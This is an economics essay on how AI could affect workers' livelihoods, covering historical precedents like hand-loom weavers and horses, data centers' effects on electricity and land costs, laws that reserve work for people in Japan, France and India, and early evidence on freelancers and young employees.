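Moving to a factory town was also expensive and unhealthy. In 1820 cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than hand-loom weavers, but some of this was no real gain. Brown (2009), in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, found that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to make up for high rents and poor sanitation.

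The remaining work was also insecure. According to the local history site Cottontown, manufacturers who installed power looms still gave work to hand-loom weavers but laid them off first. A company that uses AI for its regular work could treat people the same way, hiring them when it runs short of compute and laying them off when it has enough.

The weavers had little power to demand a larger share of the gains. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit another local factory. This is a precedent for the concern Thompson and colleagues raise about the political power of AI's owners.

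In some ways the weavers had an easier competitor than workers facing AI would. *The Industrial Revolution*, an old history, notes that machines had greatly improved the quality of yarn but had improved cloth much less. The power loom was also better at only one kind of work, and the rest of the economy still needed people. Even so, real pay in the cotton factories hardly rose until about 1850. A weaver who was 25 in 1806, when the trade still paid 20 shillings a week, would have been 69 by then.

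## Competition for land, energy and other shared inputs

The hand-loom weavers lost their living because the price of their work fell. A weaker producer can also fail without losing customers or cutting prices, if a stronger competitor drives up the cost of something both producers need. For workers facing AI, the inputs to worry about are probably energy and land.

### How growing firms close weaker ones

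A 2003 trade model by the economist Marc Melitz works this way. Firms differ in productivity, and each pays some fixed costs to operate. Exporting adds further fixed costs, so only the more productive firms export. When a country opens to trade, these firms expand, and new firms start up in the hope of joining them. Hiring by both groups raises the real wage until the least productive firms can't cover their costs and close. The model leaves out direct pressure from imports, which Melitz thought might also matter.

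Suppose a furniture workshop sells $300,000 of goods a year. It spends $100,000 on materials and rent and pays five workers $36,000 each, which leaves the owner $20,000. An exporter then opens nearby and offers workers $42,000, which the workshop has to match. Its payroll rises from $180,000 to $210,000, so it loses $10,000 a year even though its sales haven't changed.

In Melitz's trade model, expanding exporters bid up wages, and the least productive firms close because they can't afford them. Workers gain because they sell the input whose price rises. A carpenter whose workshop closes can move to an exporter for better pay. AI mostly bids for chips, electricity and land, which most workers buy rather than sell, so its demand raises workers' costs, just as the exporters' demand for labor raised the workshop's.

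A caretaker might earn $2,400 a month and pay $900 for rent, $150 for energy and $1,100 for food and other necessities, which leaves $250. If rent rises by a quarter and the energy bill by 60 percent, the same necessities cost $2,465, and the caretaker is $65 short every month. The subsistence wage has then risen above the caretaker's pay, even though that pay hasn't changed. This could happen even if the optimists are right that AI won't push wages down.

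### Little evidence from small firms

There is little direct evidence that small firms close because larger competitors drive up their rents and wages. The studies of Walmart and Amazon mostly measured sales and closures, not what small firms paid for rent or staff. In Mexico, average pay at the smallest factories fell slightly as Walmart expanded, so rising wages were probably not their main problem. Chinese furniture factories competed with those in North Carolina, but not for local land or workers.

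Data centers raise other firms' costs. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial electricity prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour at the utilities they studied (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A small factory that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year would pay $5,400 more annually, which would hurt the business but seldom force it to close.

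Other local businesses may gain more than they lose. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that US counties where data centers grew had lasting gains in jobs and in the number of business establishments. As with Walmart, though, the total could rise even if some older firms closed.

### From 26 million horses to 3 million

Horses are the usual example of workers whose upkeep came to cost more than their work was worth. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, 14 million in 1940 and 3 million in 1960.

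Feed became cheaper during this time, so Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses instead lost the competition for urban stable land and for the human time needed to look after them. Suppose a cab horse brings in $300 a year and costs $100 in feed, $80 in stable rent and $100 in care, leaving its owner $20. If a garage owner would pay $130 for the stable, the horse's owner must match that to keep it, and loses $30 a year even though the horse pulls as well as ever.

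This explanation fits cities better than farms, which had plenty of room for stables. But roughly a quarter of American cropland went to feeding horses and mules, and a farmer who bought a tractor could grow food for people on the land that had fed his animals.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, emphasizes income instead. Engines made hauling and plowing so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its keep. Both explanations could be true, and the number of horses alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Tabarrok expects people to do better than horses because they are less similar to AI than horses were to engines, can use new technology, and own things.

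### Whether people are different

Tabarrok thinks engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, meaning one engine could replace about the same number of horses at any task. AI, however, might replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, which would leave people room to specialize. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes.

The history of horses doesn't fit this very well. Engines replaced horses on city streets long before they did on many farms, so the engine's lead must have varied a lot between tasks. For a few decades horses kept the work where that lead was smallest, but then they lost most of that too. Restrepo's model also lets AI's lead vary between tasks, and the price of compute still caps pay in the model. Tabarrok concedes that specializing may raise people's output without raising their wages, because the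 price of their products could fall faster than their output rises.

The second difference is that farmers could drive tractors, while horses could not. Many farmers still earned a good living after food prices fell because each of them produced so much more. Horses had also benefited from technology in the 19th century, when mechanical reapers let a horse harvest far more grain and railways brought freight for horses to haul from the station. The number of horses kept growing until engines could do the pulling. Tractors helped farmers because only a person could drive one. If AI is better at most tasks but not all, new tools could still help people in the same way, but an AI that is better at every task can use the new tools itself.

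Ownership is the most convincing difference between workers and horses. Horses didn't own the engines that replaced them, and the engines' owners spent their new wealth mostly on things horses couldn't provide. People own AI, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of the income on goods and services that other people produce. That spending depends on the owners wanting human work. An investor who spends the profits on AI services and a second home does nothing for workers' wages and may raise their rents. The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered, to more than 6 million, because people enjoy keeping them, mostly for riding, sport and company.

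Tabarrok describes two situations in which his argument would fail. Fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence might take over many jobs without making the economy much richer. Or people might spend most of their income on something only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world.

### How much AI can pay for electricity

Smith's main fear about shared inputs is that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. The owners could pay more than most households. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, including cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 15 cents. If the price rises by 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, it costs 45 cents and the owner still has $2.55 an hour for everything else, so the chip keeps running. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours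 a month would pay $180 more each month.

Households are safer than this comparison suggests because there are not enough chips to use most of the world's electricity. Smith points out that turning energy into compute is very expensive, so chips may run short long before AI uses the energy people need. But this protection will weaken if the supply of chips keeps growing much faster than the supply of electricity.

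### What data centers have done to household bills

Up to 2024, data centers hardly raised American household electricity bills and may have lowered them. Power lines and plants have large fixed costs. If $1 million of these costs is spread over 10 million kilowatt-hours, the price of each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of them. A data center that buys another 2.5 million kilowatt-hours lowers that to 8 cents. But new demand also means running more expensive power plants, so bills could rise or fall overall.

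Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that between 2015 and 2024, each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. Companies may build data centers where power is already cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. The researchers therefore used a 1947 plan for interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables later followed those highways and attracted data centers, but the plan should have little other effect on power prices. The plan only weakly predicts where data centers were built, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, an institute that power companies fund.

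New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compared ZIP codes in 24 states from 2014 to 2024 and found that data centers had almost no effect on electric bills. Monthly bills were about $2 higher where a data center had opened, on an average bill of $164, and this difference was not statistically significant in stricter tests.

Estimates that include 2025 tend to show small increases in household electricity prices. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from an energy research group, links a doubling of a utility's data center capacity to a 0.62 percent rise in household prices, or less than $1 a month. The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers put the increase at $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 1 percent of what American households pay. An MIT paper puts it at 2.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential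 Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

Electricity prices rose much more sharply than the national average in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was $269.92 per megawatt per day, up from $28.92 the year before. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026) reports that household bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent as a result, and that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63 percent of the auction price increase to data centers. Very little of the new demand from data centers came from New Jersey.

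PJM buys capacity in advance, so much of the later cost is for data centers that may never open. The market monitor attributed $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the costs in four recent auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion in one of these auctions, held in December 2025, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of this was for data centers not yet built.

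High prices would normally attract new power plants, but Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* that permits, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand have held them back. PJM still failed to buy enough capacity in its two latest auctions to meet its reserve target. A new power plant takes six or seven years to build and a data center only two or three, so households could face high prices for years even if supply eventually catches up.

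The cost also falls unevenly. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) summarizes an estimate that data center growth added $8.25 billion to the cost of grid infrastructure in 2025, and that data centers paid 38 percent of that. Residents paid most of the rest. The residents' share would average only about $40 a year across all American households, but lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate part of it, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

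### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for the next few years are higher than most of the measured effects. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen in Texas if 371 announced projects all opened by 2030. In one representative case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from the cost of power lines. If companies could build new gas plants near the data centers, the increase would be 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

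PJM forecasts that its peak summer demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, mostly because of data centers. Such forecasts depend on projects that companies may cancel. Even the Texas estimate is only about 9 percent of the average American price, far below the 60 percent rise in the caretaker's energy bill.

### Land and water

Alvarez and colleagues found that data centers added jobs nearby but also caused lasting increases in house prices and in the amount of water that public systems withdrew. A homeowner who gets one of the new jobs also benefits from the higher house prices, while a tenant who doesn't get one may just pay more rent. The paper covers 1995 to 2020, before companies began building the huge data centers that AI uses.

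Competition for land is local. Pro Builder's *Data Centers Have a Mixed Impact on the Housing Market* reports that 92 percent of US counties have no mapped data center. Tenants can therefore avoid competition for land more easily than competition for electricity, which crosses state lines. A data center's water use depends partly on how it cools its chips. Newer closed-loop systems can use as little as a tenth of the water that older ones do, but they need more electricity.

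### Limits on what data centers may take

Smith proposes laws to keep AI from using too much of the energy and land that people need, though not necessarily the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He also considers taxing AI's owners. A limit on data centers could help workers by holding down their bills and by keeping compute scarce, which protects the human doctor in Smith's example. But the limit would also make AI more expensive for everyone who uses it, including workers.

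State legislators have introduced bans on new data centers, and many towns have imposed moratoriums. In March 2026, technology companies pledged at the White House to protect households from the costs. PJM's market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's existing rules.

PJM proposed new rules in August. From June 2027, new customers using 50 megawatts or more would be the first to lose power in a heatwave or cold snap unless they had brought their own supply (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). PJM would also stop buying capacity for them in its auctions, so their demand would no longer raise the capacity price for households. The plan needed federal approval. Some competition would remain, because a data center with its own gas plant would still need gas and turbines that could have supplied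 other people.

A tax to repay households might cost AI companies little. If the Texas forecast is right, the state's roughly 11 million households would together pay about $180 million more a month. The new data centers would use about 20 billion kilowatt-hours a month at 70 percent of capacity, so a tax of less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise enough to repay the households. By comparison, the chip that rents for $3 an hour brings in $2 per kilowatt-hour.

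### Assets and votes

People who own assets or can vote don't have to live on wages alone. If the caretaker owned the apartment outright, the rise in rents would do no harm, and the caretaker could easily afford $90 more for energy. Someone with shares in a power company might even gain from higher prices. These assets don't keep anyone in paid work, but they make losing it much less dangerous. People without them would depend on the government to tax AI or limit how much land and energy it uses.

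Smith doubts that governments would let people starve to free up energy for AI. Widespread opposition to data centers suggests that American politicians would have reason to listen to voters. But Smith also gives examples of markets sending scarce resources to richer buyers elsewhere. Farming uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, even though those households can vote. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people, who had no vote over their British rulers. If AI raises the world price of gas, a family in a poor country that imports gas will have no vote where the data centers are and probably won't own shares in them.

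## Laws that reserve markets for the weaker competitor

Voters who can restrict data centers can also demand laws that keep AI out of certain kinds of work. Such laws could preserve jobs even if AI were better at every task. For decades, Japan, France and India used similar laws to protect small firms from larger competitors.

Customers pay for this protection, and they pay more as the excluded competitor improves. Suppose a court accepts only translations by people, and a translator does 250 documents a year at $200 each, for an income of $50,000. If AI would charge $160 a document, the rule costs her customers $10,000 a year. If AI's price falls to $1, the rule costs them $49,750, which is almost her whole income.

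As that cost grows, customers gain more by avoiding the rule. Some will press for repeal. Others will buy from a place where the law doesn't apply, or from a competitor whose product falls just outside the law's wording.

### Japan's limits on large stores

Japan's Large-Scale Retail Store Law of 1974 required government approval for large new stores. The threshold was 3,000 square meters in the largest cities and 1,500 elsewhere (Flath 2003, *Regulation, Distribution Efficiency, and Retail Density*). In 1978 the government lowered it to 500, which brought many grocery stores under the law.

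Approval typically took at least two years. The applicant had to appear before a local panel that included owners of shops likely to lose customers. Panels often recommended shorter hours, and many wanted the store to offer classes in calligraphy or flower arranging at a loss. By 1984 companies were filing fewer than 500 applications a year.

In 1989 the US government complained that the law kept out American consumer goods. Japan sped up approvals in 1992 and raised the threshold to 1,000 square meters in 1994. In 2000 it replaced the law with one that covers noise and traffic but not harm to other shops.

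*Incumbent's Price Response to New Entry* (Abe and Kawaguchi, 2009) reports that the number of small food shops fell by about 50 percent after 1991, while the number of medium and large food stores rose by about 20 percent. But the looser law was only one cause. Flath estimates that growth in the number of large stores explains a little less than half of the fall in the total number of shops between 1985 and 1997, and that rising car ownership mattered slightly more.

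*The Effect of Relaxation of Entry Restrictions for Large-Scale Retailers* (Matsuura and Sugano, 2009) compared areas that gained their first large store between 1997 and 2004 with similar areas that did not. Small shops did no worse where a large store had opened, and in some provincial areas their sales and employment grew faster. This fits Igami's finding that large supermarkets in Tokyo mainly hurt medium-sized and large rivals. However, people can drive to a large store in the next area, so new stores may have hurt small shops in both groups of areas.

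The law also had a gap. It restricted floor space, so a chain could open hundreds of convenience stores without approval. In *Japan's Retail Revolution*, Smitka describes how streets of family shops declined along with the department stores near railway stations. Convenience chains, medium-sized supermarkets and roadside stores took their place. A law that reserves work for people could have a similar gap. If it bans AI from giving legal advice, for example, a company might sell software that fills in legal forms.

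### France's approval boards

France passed a similar law, the *loi Royer*, in December 1973. Anyone who wanted to open a shop larger than 1,500 square meters, or 1,000 in smaller towns, needed the approval of a regional board. Each board had nine representatives of shopkeepers and craftsmen, nine local politicians and two consumer representatives. From 1975 to 1998 the boards approved about 40 percent of applications. In the 1980s, applicants often had to help pay for a road or a swimming pool to win approval.

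In *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?*, Bertrand and Kramarz used these decisions to estimate the law's effect on jobs. A simple comparison could mislead, because boards might approve more stores where the economy was already growing, so the researchers also used election results. The self-employed supported right-wing parties, and the boards approved less floor space where those parties were strong.

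Both methods showed that retail employment grew more slowly where boards approved less. If companies had built every store they applied for, retail employment would have been about 15 percent higher. A more cautious calculation, which allows for several companies applying to fill the same gap in the market, gives 3 percent for food shops.

The law seems to have helped small shops keep a larger share of retail jobs, although the estimated size of this effect depends heavily on the method. But the combined market share of supermarkets and the even larger "megastores" still rose from about 13 percent in 1970 to 61 percent in 1997.

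### India's reserved products

India reserved certain products for small manufacturers. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) reports that the list grew from 47 products in 1967 to more than 1,000 by 1996. From 1999, a manufacturer generally counted as small if its plant and machinery had cost no more than 10 million rupees. Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but they could not increase their output unless they exported most of it.

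Imports weakened this protection after India opened its markets in 1991, because foreign factories could be any size. India began removing products from the list in large numbers in 1997 and removed the last ones in 2015.

Martin and colleagues followed individual factories from 2000 to 2007. The table shows how employment changed after a product lost its protection.

| Factories making the product | Change in employment |
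|---|---|
| Small, already making it | Fell by nearly 6 percent |
| Large, already making it | Rose by about 4 percent |
| Small, new to the product | No clear change |
| Large, new to the product | Rose by about 13 percent |

These figures leave out the jobs lost when factories closed, so they probably understate the harm to small producers. But not all small producers were harmed. Among factories already making a product, those just below the size limit increased their investment the most after the product lost its protection. They had apparently been avoiding growth because they would have lost the right to make the product if they exceeded the limit.

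Total factory employment rose by about 6 percent in a district with average exposure to the change, though some of that gain may have come at the expense of neighboring districts. The researchers found no clear effect on employment in small informal workshops.

So protection probably reduced employment in both France and India. That finding applies poorly to AI, because supermarkets and large factories need staff, while a company that replaces ten translators with AI may hire nobody. A law against AI translation would be much less likely to reduce the number of translation jobs. It could still reduce employment elsewhere, because a client who pays $200 for a human translation instead of $1 for an AI one has $199 less to spend on other things. But if AI could do all the other work too, little of that $199 would have paid for human labor.

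### Large firms behind the barrier

Laws meant to protect small firms also protected large ones that had entered the market before the law or had already won approval. In France, retail chains became more dominant in areas where boards approved less new floor space. A chain was about 5 percent less likely to win approval in a town where the board had already approved another chain's store. Established supermarkets had representatives on the boards. Bertrand and Kramarz's estimates imply that doubling the approved floor space would have lowered food prices by about 1.2 percent.

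Japanese supermarkets seem to have benefited too. Abe and Kawaguchi found that existing supermarkets cut their prices for curry paste, bottled tea and instant noodles by 0.4 to 3.1 percent when a large store opened within 1.5 kilometers. The cuts were larger where there had been only one supermarket. *The Effect of Large-Scale Retailers on Price Level* (Shimotsu, 2014) examined 158 cities between 1977 and 1992, when the law was at its strictest. Prices fell by roughly 0.3 to 1.3 percent where large stores' share of floor space rose by 10 percentage points.

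Professional licensing could have the same effect with AI. If only a licensed lawyer may sign a contract review, an established partner could use AI to review hundreds of contracts a week and sign every review. The law would protect the partner from AI companies and unlicensed competitors, but it wouldn't protect the junior lawyers who used to read the contracts.

### Rules that keep people in the work

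Several rules in force in 2025 or 2026 require a person to do or decide something that software might otherwise handle.

| Rule | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on therapy (August 2025) | A licensed professional must treat the client and make the decisions | AI for notes, scheduling and billing |
| California law on health insurers (January 2025) | A doctor or other qualified professional must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | AI that sorts cases and makes recommendations |
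| EU data protection law (2018) | Companies may not make decisions with serious effects on a person entirely by machine, with some exceptions such as consent | AI that prepares a decision for a person to make |
| Hollywood writers' contract (2023 to May 2026) | Studios may not treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it | Making fewer series |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract (to September 2030) | Ports may not use equipment that works without any human involvement | Partly automated equipment |

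There is little evidence of how many jobs these rules have preserved. Economists know more about licensing in general, which keeps out other people as well as machines. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. A license may therefore protect those who already have one while shutting out workers who have lost their jobs to AI.

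Licensing rules can also loosen. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

Minimum staffing rules also cannot prevent job losses when employers start fewer projects. The writers' contract set a minimum number of writers for many series, but it did not require studios to order any series. The Writers Guild counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one. The main reasons were studio cutbacks and a strike that had interrupted production, rather than AI.

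The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. It blames decades of slow wage growth on policies that weakened unions and eroded the minimum wage, not on technology. That may be right about the past, when employers still needed people to run the machines. But a union's power depends largely on how much a strike would cost the employer, which would be very little if AI could do all of the strikers' work. Unions would therefore do better to negotiate limits on AI while employers still need their members, as Hollywood writers did in 2023.

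### A real job or only a signature

A law can require a human decision without creating much human work. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months using software that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments for routine tests.

A rule that only requires a doctor to make each decision can be met with very different amounts of work. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, less than three weeks' work for one doctor. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours and keep nearly 150 doctors busy for the two months.

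Signing without reading also defeats the purpose of accountability. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds cannot find a mistake, and blaming that doctor afterwards does not help the patient. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance on the EU rule that calls for meaningful human oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Even so, a conscientious reviewer may come to approve almost everything if the AI is nearly always right.

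Rules preserve more work when they require a person to perform the task or set a minimum number of staff. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, so an attendant has to fill every tank. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general hospital wards. A hospital there can use AI to monitor patients, but it still cannot assign ten of them to one nurse. These rules are harder to reduce to a formality because they require actual labor, which also makes them more expensive.

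### What the protection buys

Critics see such rules as an expensive form of income support. In the translation example, taxpayers could give the translator $49,750 a year and let everyone buy translations for $1. She would be almost as well off without working, and people who cannot afford $200 could have their documents translated too. The cost would also fall on taxpayers in general instead of on those who need court translations, many of whom are recent immigrants with little money.

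Defenders of these laws can reply that voters may not agree to pay the translator, or may stop paying after the next election. France's 1973 law did include money for elderly shopkeepers, so a government can both reserve a market and pay the weaker competitors. Some people would also rather earn $50,000 than be given it, but that is a weaker reason to make someone else pay more for a translation they could get for $1.

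Rival firms and countries can get around the rules more easily in some kinds of work than in others. If a port refuses automated cranes, shippers can send some cargo through Canada. If a country bans AI from designing clothes, its shops can import clothes that AI designed elsewhere. A rule is easier to enforce when the work must pass through a public office, such as a court that checks who translated a document, or when a person must do it on site, as in a hospital.

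The better argument for protection is that it gives people time. Temporary protection was enough for a Japanese shopkeeper who was 45 when the 1974 law passed and 65 when the government raised the size limit in 1994. It would have been much less useful to a 25-year-old who opened a shop in 1990 thinking the law made the trade safe.

A government could avoid drawing young people into a declining occupation by protecting only those already in it. For example, a court could keep its current translators until they retire and replace each one who leaves with AI. The cost of the protection would shrink every year, but the occupation would offer no jobs to the next generation.

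## What AI has done to workers so far

Few workers who have faced AI since 2022 had a law reserving their work for people. Freelancers who sell writing, translations or pictures online had the least protection, because a client who prefers AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. Several economists have measured what happened to these freelancers. The evidence for similar effects among employees is weaker and more disputed.

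### Writers, translators and illustrators

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest websites for hiring freelancers. They compared freelancers whose work the new AI tools could do with those the tools hardly affected at first, such as video editors and data entry workers. Their Brookings article on the study, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, proofreaders, copyeditors and others who work with text won about 2 percent fewer contracts per month and earned about 5 percent less. Designers lost about as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared earlier that year. Since earnings fell more than contracts, the average contract seems to have paid about 3 percent less. The data end six to eight months after each release, when the losses were still growing.

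Counts of job posts show much larger falls. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. It found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to posts for jobs that needed a lot of manual work. The Decoder reports that posts for writing jobs alone fell by 30 percent. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after the image generators appeared.

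In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted freelance job posts into 116 skill groups and estimated how demand would have developed without ChatGPT. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI could replace was 20 to 50 percent below that estimate, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand rose for skills that AI complemented or did not affect, so a general slump in freelancing can't explain the drop.

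A drop of about 20 percent in job posts and a drop of 2 percent in contracts per freelancer can both be right if some freelancers leave. Suppose 500 writers share 1,000 jobs a month, each getting two. If clients post only 790 jobs and 100 writers leave, the remaining 400 still get almost two each, so a study that followed only those 400 would find hardly any harm.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that the number of active freelancers fell after ChatGPT's release, but the number of writing and translation jobs fell faster. It also cites a study that found translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average.

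Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied what happened when an online marketplace for finished pictures began accepting AI pictures. Customers had more to choose from and bought more, but the AI pictures seem to have crowded out artists who worked without AI.

Freelancers could hardly win back customers who switched to AI by cutting prices. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending on online labor and AI, finds that the most exposed businesses replaced each dollar of labor with 3 cents of AI. At that rate, $6 of AI would replace a $200 translation.

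### Why a good reputation helped less

Hui and his co-authors found that freelancers with the strongest records lost more contracts and more income than others in the same occupation. These freelancers might have expected to be the safest, since shops that set themselves apart from Walmart lost less than those that imitated it. One explanation for their larger losses is that AI lets a mediocre copywriter produce something close to a top copywriter's work, so clients see less reason to pay for the top one.

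Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested this idea with data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, based on the freelancer's hourly rate and profile, which lists skills, education, past jobs and client reviews. They then checked which information the predictions depended on and whether this changed more in fields where AI could do more of the work.

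In the fields most exposed to AI, such as translation, freelance contracts fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed fields, such as music production, and by 9.6 percent in the last year of the data. Freelancers' skills, credentials and reviews became less predictive of who got the work, and price became more predictive. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the shift toward cheaper freelancers in the most exposed fields reached 7.9 percent by the end of the period.

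AI therefore seems to have competed with freelancers directly and also made them closer substitutes for one another. Siddiq and Zhang can't fully rule out the alternative explanation that clients began posting different kinds of jobs. They may also have understated the losses, because they collected the profiles in March 2026 and missed everyone who had closed an account by then.

### Freelancers who use AI themselves

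Many freelancers now use AI in their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, calls their position an "adoption bind" because their clients could use the same tools instead of hiring them.

Other freelancers have the tools too. Suppose a designer charges $100 for a logo that takes five hours, and AI cuts the time to one hour. At first the designer earns $100 an hour instead of $20. If competitors then bid the price down to $20, the designer is back to $20 an hour and needs five times as many clients to earn the same income.

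Pay for some AI work has started to fall. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance websites, reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13 percent. This implies that clients spent about 65 percent more on such work. But income from basic AI tasks fell by 28 percent, so the gains probably went to freelancers who took on more complex projects.

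Correcting AI output is another growing but poorly paid line of work. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports that freelancers complain of low offers for it.

Researchers at OpenAI and Upwork report a more favorable result. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that clients offered about 52 percent more for fixed-price jobs involving AI than for other jobs posted in the same field and month. These are posted budgets, so freelancers may have received different amounts, and the AI jobs also combined slightly more tasks. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers.

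Chin and colleagues also compared what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a pattern of simple substitution, in which either people used ChatGPT heavily for the work and its share of Upwork posts fell, or they used it little and the share rose. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the market. The other 20 kinds of work did not fit the pattern, so how much people use AI for a task only roughly predicts whether freelancers will lose it.

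A field that gains market share may still have less work if the whole market shrinks. Huxiu reports that Upwork posts fell by 19.1 percent in the first half of 2026, so a field whose share grew by a tenth would have lost about 11 percent of its posts. Entry-level posts fell by 29.3 percent, which gives newcomers fewer chances to earn their first reviews. These counts have no comparison group, and some clients may have moved to other websites.

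### Young employees in exposed occupations

The best-known study of ordinary employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It tracks firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by how much AI could help with or take over the work.

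They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110, but there were only 89. The shortfall is

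*1 − 89/110 ≈ 19 percent*

By the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Employment of young people fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from courses and manuals more easily than what they learn on the job.

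On Upwork, by contrast, the most established freelancers lost the most. One likely reason is that a client can judge a finished article without caring who wrote it, whereas an employer also needs someone who knows the firm and its customers. A good reputation on a website is mainly a sign to strangers that the work will be good, and AI can make that sign less valuable.

Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and unexposed occupations, while employers hired fewer young people in the exposed ones. This fits poorly with the comparative-advantage argument, in which wages fall until everyone has a job. Hand-loom weavers had almost the opposite experience, keeping their work for decades as their pay collapsed. But the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations, and wages may take longer than three and a half years to adjust.

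### Why other researchers find little effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap in job growth between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to 9. But the adjustment might also remove part of AI's effect if AI replaces what graduates learn.

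Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they were already back to roughly where they were before the boom, and young workers in them have fallen much further behind since.

The size of the gap for young workers depends heavily on the data used. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that stayed in business. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration.

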